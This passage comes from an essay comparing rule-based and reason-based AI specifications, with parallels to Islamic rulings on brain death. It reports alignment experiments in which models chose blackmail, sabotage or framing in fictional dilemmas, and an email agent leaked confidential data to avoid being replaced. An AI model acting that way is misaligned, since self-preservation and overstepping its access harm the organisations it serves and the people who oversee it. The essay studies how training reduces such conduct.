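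Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model, Claude. Li and colleagues associate it with the view that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rules don't cover. They contrast this with teaching a model a clear set of rules, and attribute some of the differences between the constitution and the 2025 Model Spec to these two approaches.

Publishing a principle does not make a model follow it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026).

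### Experiments with reasons and examples

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training on good actions alone with training on good actions plus reasons. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers in the training data also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

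A later experiment used training data less similar to the test, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. About 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as some 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than how to pass the test.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the answers that gave reasons were also better in other ways. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, which may have improved the advice itself as well as the explanation. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

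Li and colleagues found a similar benefit in two open-weight models. In their test, an AI that handles a company's email learns that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 68% of the time before any training of this kind. The rate fell to 48% after training on example conversations with written reasoning, and to 5% after training on documents explaining the principles and then on example conversations. The corresponding rates for Qwen3-32B were 54%, 14% and 7%. With many more examples, training Qwen3-32B on conversations with written reasoning worked nearly as well as training it on documents and then conversations.

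*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that classifiers, which are simpler systems, also learned faster and generalised better when their training examples came with explanations.

These experiments all involve unfamiliar situations in which people largely agree on the answer. Hardly anyone thinks, for example, that an email assistant should leak secrets to avoid being replaced. The experiments show that reasons help a model apply an agreed principle in a new setting, but they don't test cases like brain death, where competent people disagree about what the principle requires.

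### When examples contradict the reasons

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effect of such documents is easy to undo. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the AI chose the cheapest crew against the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

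The model's change of policy was partly justified, because the 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished between the two policies, and all of them favoured the cheapest crew. The other 98% fitted both. But real training data contain mistakes, and the experiment suggests that a small number of consistent mistakes could influence a model more than a large number of stated principles. Ordinary conversation would not reveal the problem, because the model's answers to questions about the charter still supported it.

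In another experiment, the documents described all seven clauses of the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one, so describing the clauses was not enough to make either model follow them reliably. However, the clauses are arbitrary priorities, such as preferring the crew with fewer voyages this year and then the one that has waited longest. Even a person who understood the charter's aim could not derive their exact order from it, so the experiment tests memory for rules more than reasoning from purposes.

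Baines and colleagues also cite mixed results from other groups, including an OpenAI study in which the effects tended to disappear after models were later trained to reason. They caution that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones. For now, teaching reasons seems to help when added to good examples but to work poorly in place of them.

### Judgment and predictability

Fixed rules are easier to predict than judgments about harm, and that would remain true even if judgment scored better on new cases. If the office licenses every machine faster than 25 km/h, a manufacturer can measure the speed and know the result, but if it licenses whatever endangers pedestrians, the manufacturer has to guess what an official will think of the delivery robot. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as part of an effort to build AI that more people can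 understand and help shape, and people understand a document less well if they can't tell how a model will apply it.

More rules can also improve performance on new cases. Li and colleagues began with five rules and expanded them in two ways, by explaining the values behind them or by adding detailed subrules of about the same total length. Both reduced misbehaviour. Before either change, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%, although one might expect explanations to give a model more room to argue its way around a rule. The experiment did not measure whether people could predict the models' choices.

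Principles can also conflict. Anthropic reports that more than 300,000 test questions about trade-offs between values exposed thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the companies' specifications, and that models from different companies had different priorities. Examples could show how to resolve such conflicts, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's specification have answers that several considerations already support, and give no guidance on difficult cases. An example on which all five values agree fits any ranking of them, so it has the same limitation as the office's 1,000 decisions.

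A sensible compromise is to use fixed rules where predictability matters most and judgment elsewhere, as OpenAI does with its firm boundaries. Deciding whether a rule applies to a new case will still sometimes take judgment, because no rule's wording can settle every case in advance.

### Referral to scholars and collective bodies

When a case has no settled answer, a system can pass it to a person, as Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot does. This design is weakest where the system matches questions to existing fatwas. If it treats a question about a milk bank as one about an ordinary wet nurse, the user gets a genuine fatwa on the wrong case, and no scholar sees the question.

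A system can instead use a detector that sends unusual questions to scholars. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 questions are new, and the detector flags 60% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. Scholars then receive 12 new questions and 49 familiar ones, while the model answers the other 8 new questions by itself. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer new questions but send scholars more familiar ones. If they are too busy to read each question carefully, the system loses some of the benefit.

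A single scholar may be able to answer within a day, but on important questions many Muslims look to councils of jurists and other experts, which take much longer. According to Ahmad's dates, the first major Islamic resolutions on brain death came 18 and 19 years after the Harvard criteria, and the Fiqh Council of North America's ruling came 50 years after. Malaysia's national fatwa council ruled on DNA paternity tests in 2012, ten years after the Muslim World League's council did.

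Some of that time goes into safeguards that an instant answer would probably lack. For DNA tests, these include government-authorised laboratories, several independent analyses and limits on who may request a test. But a collective ruling does not end disagreement, as the continuing opposition to brain death shows, and it can go out of date. Ahmad points out that machine-learning systems can now detect hidden signs of awareness in some patients who seem unresponsive. The earlier resolutions were based on a yes-or-no diagnosis, but doctors may soon have to deal with a system that gives an 87% probability that a patient's brain has irreversibly stopped working and a 13% probability of some remaining activity.

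People also need guidance while they wait for a ruling. Under the Islamic legal principle of precaution (ihtiyat), the more protective conclusion prevails when a doubt about someone's life cannot be resolved. A model could state this default, explain that jurists have not yet ruled, and refer the question to them. The default has drawbacks, since keeping one patient on a ventilator may mean that another dies waiting for a transplant.
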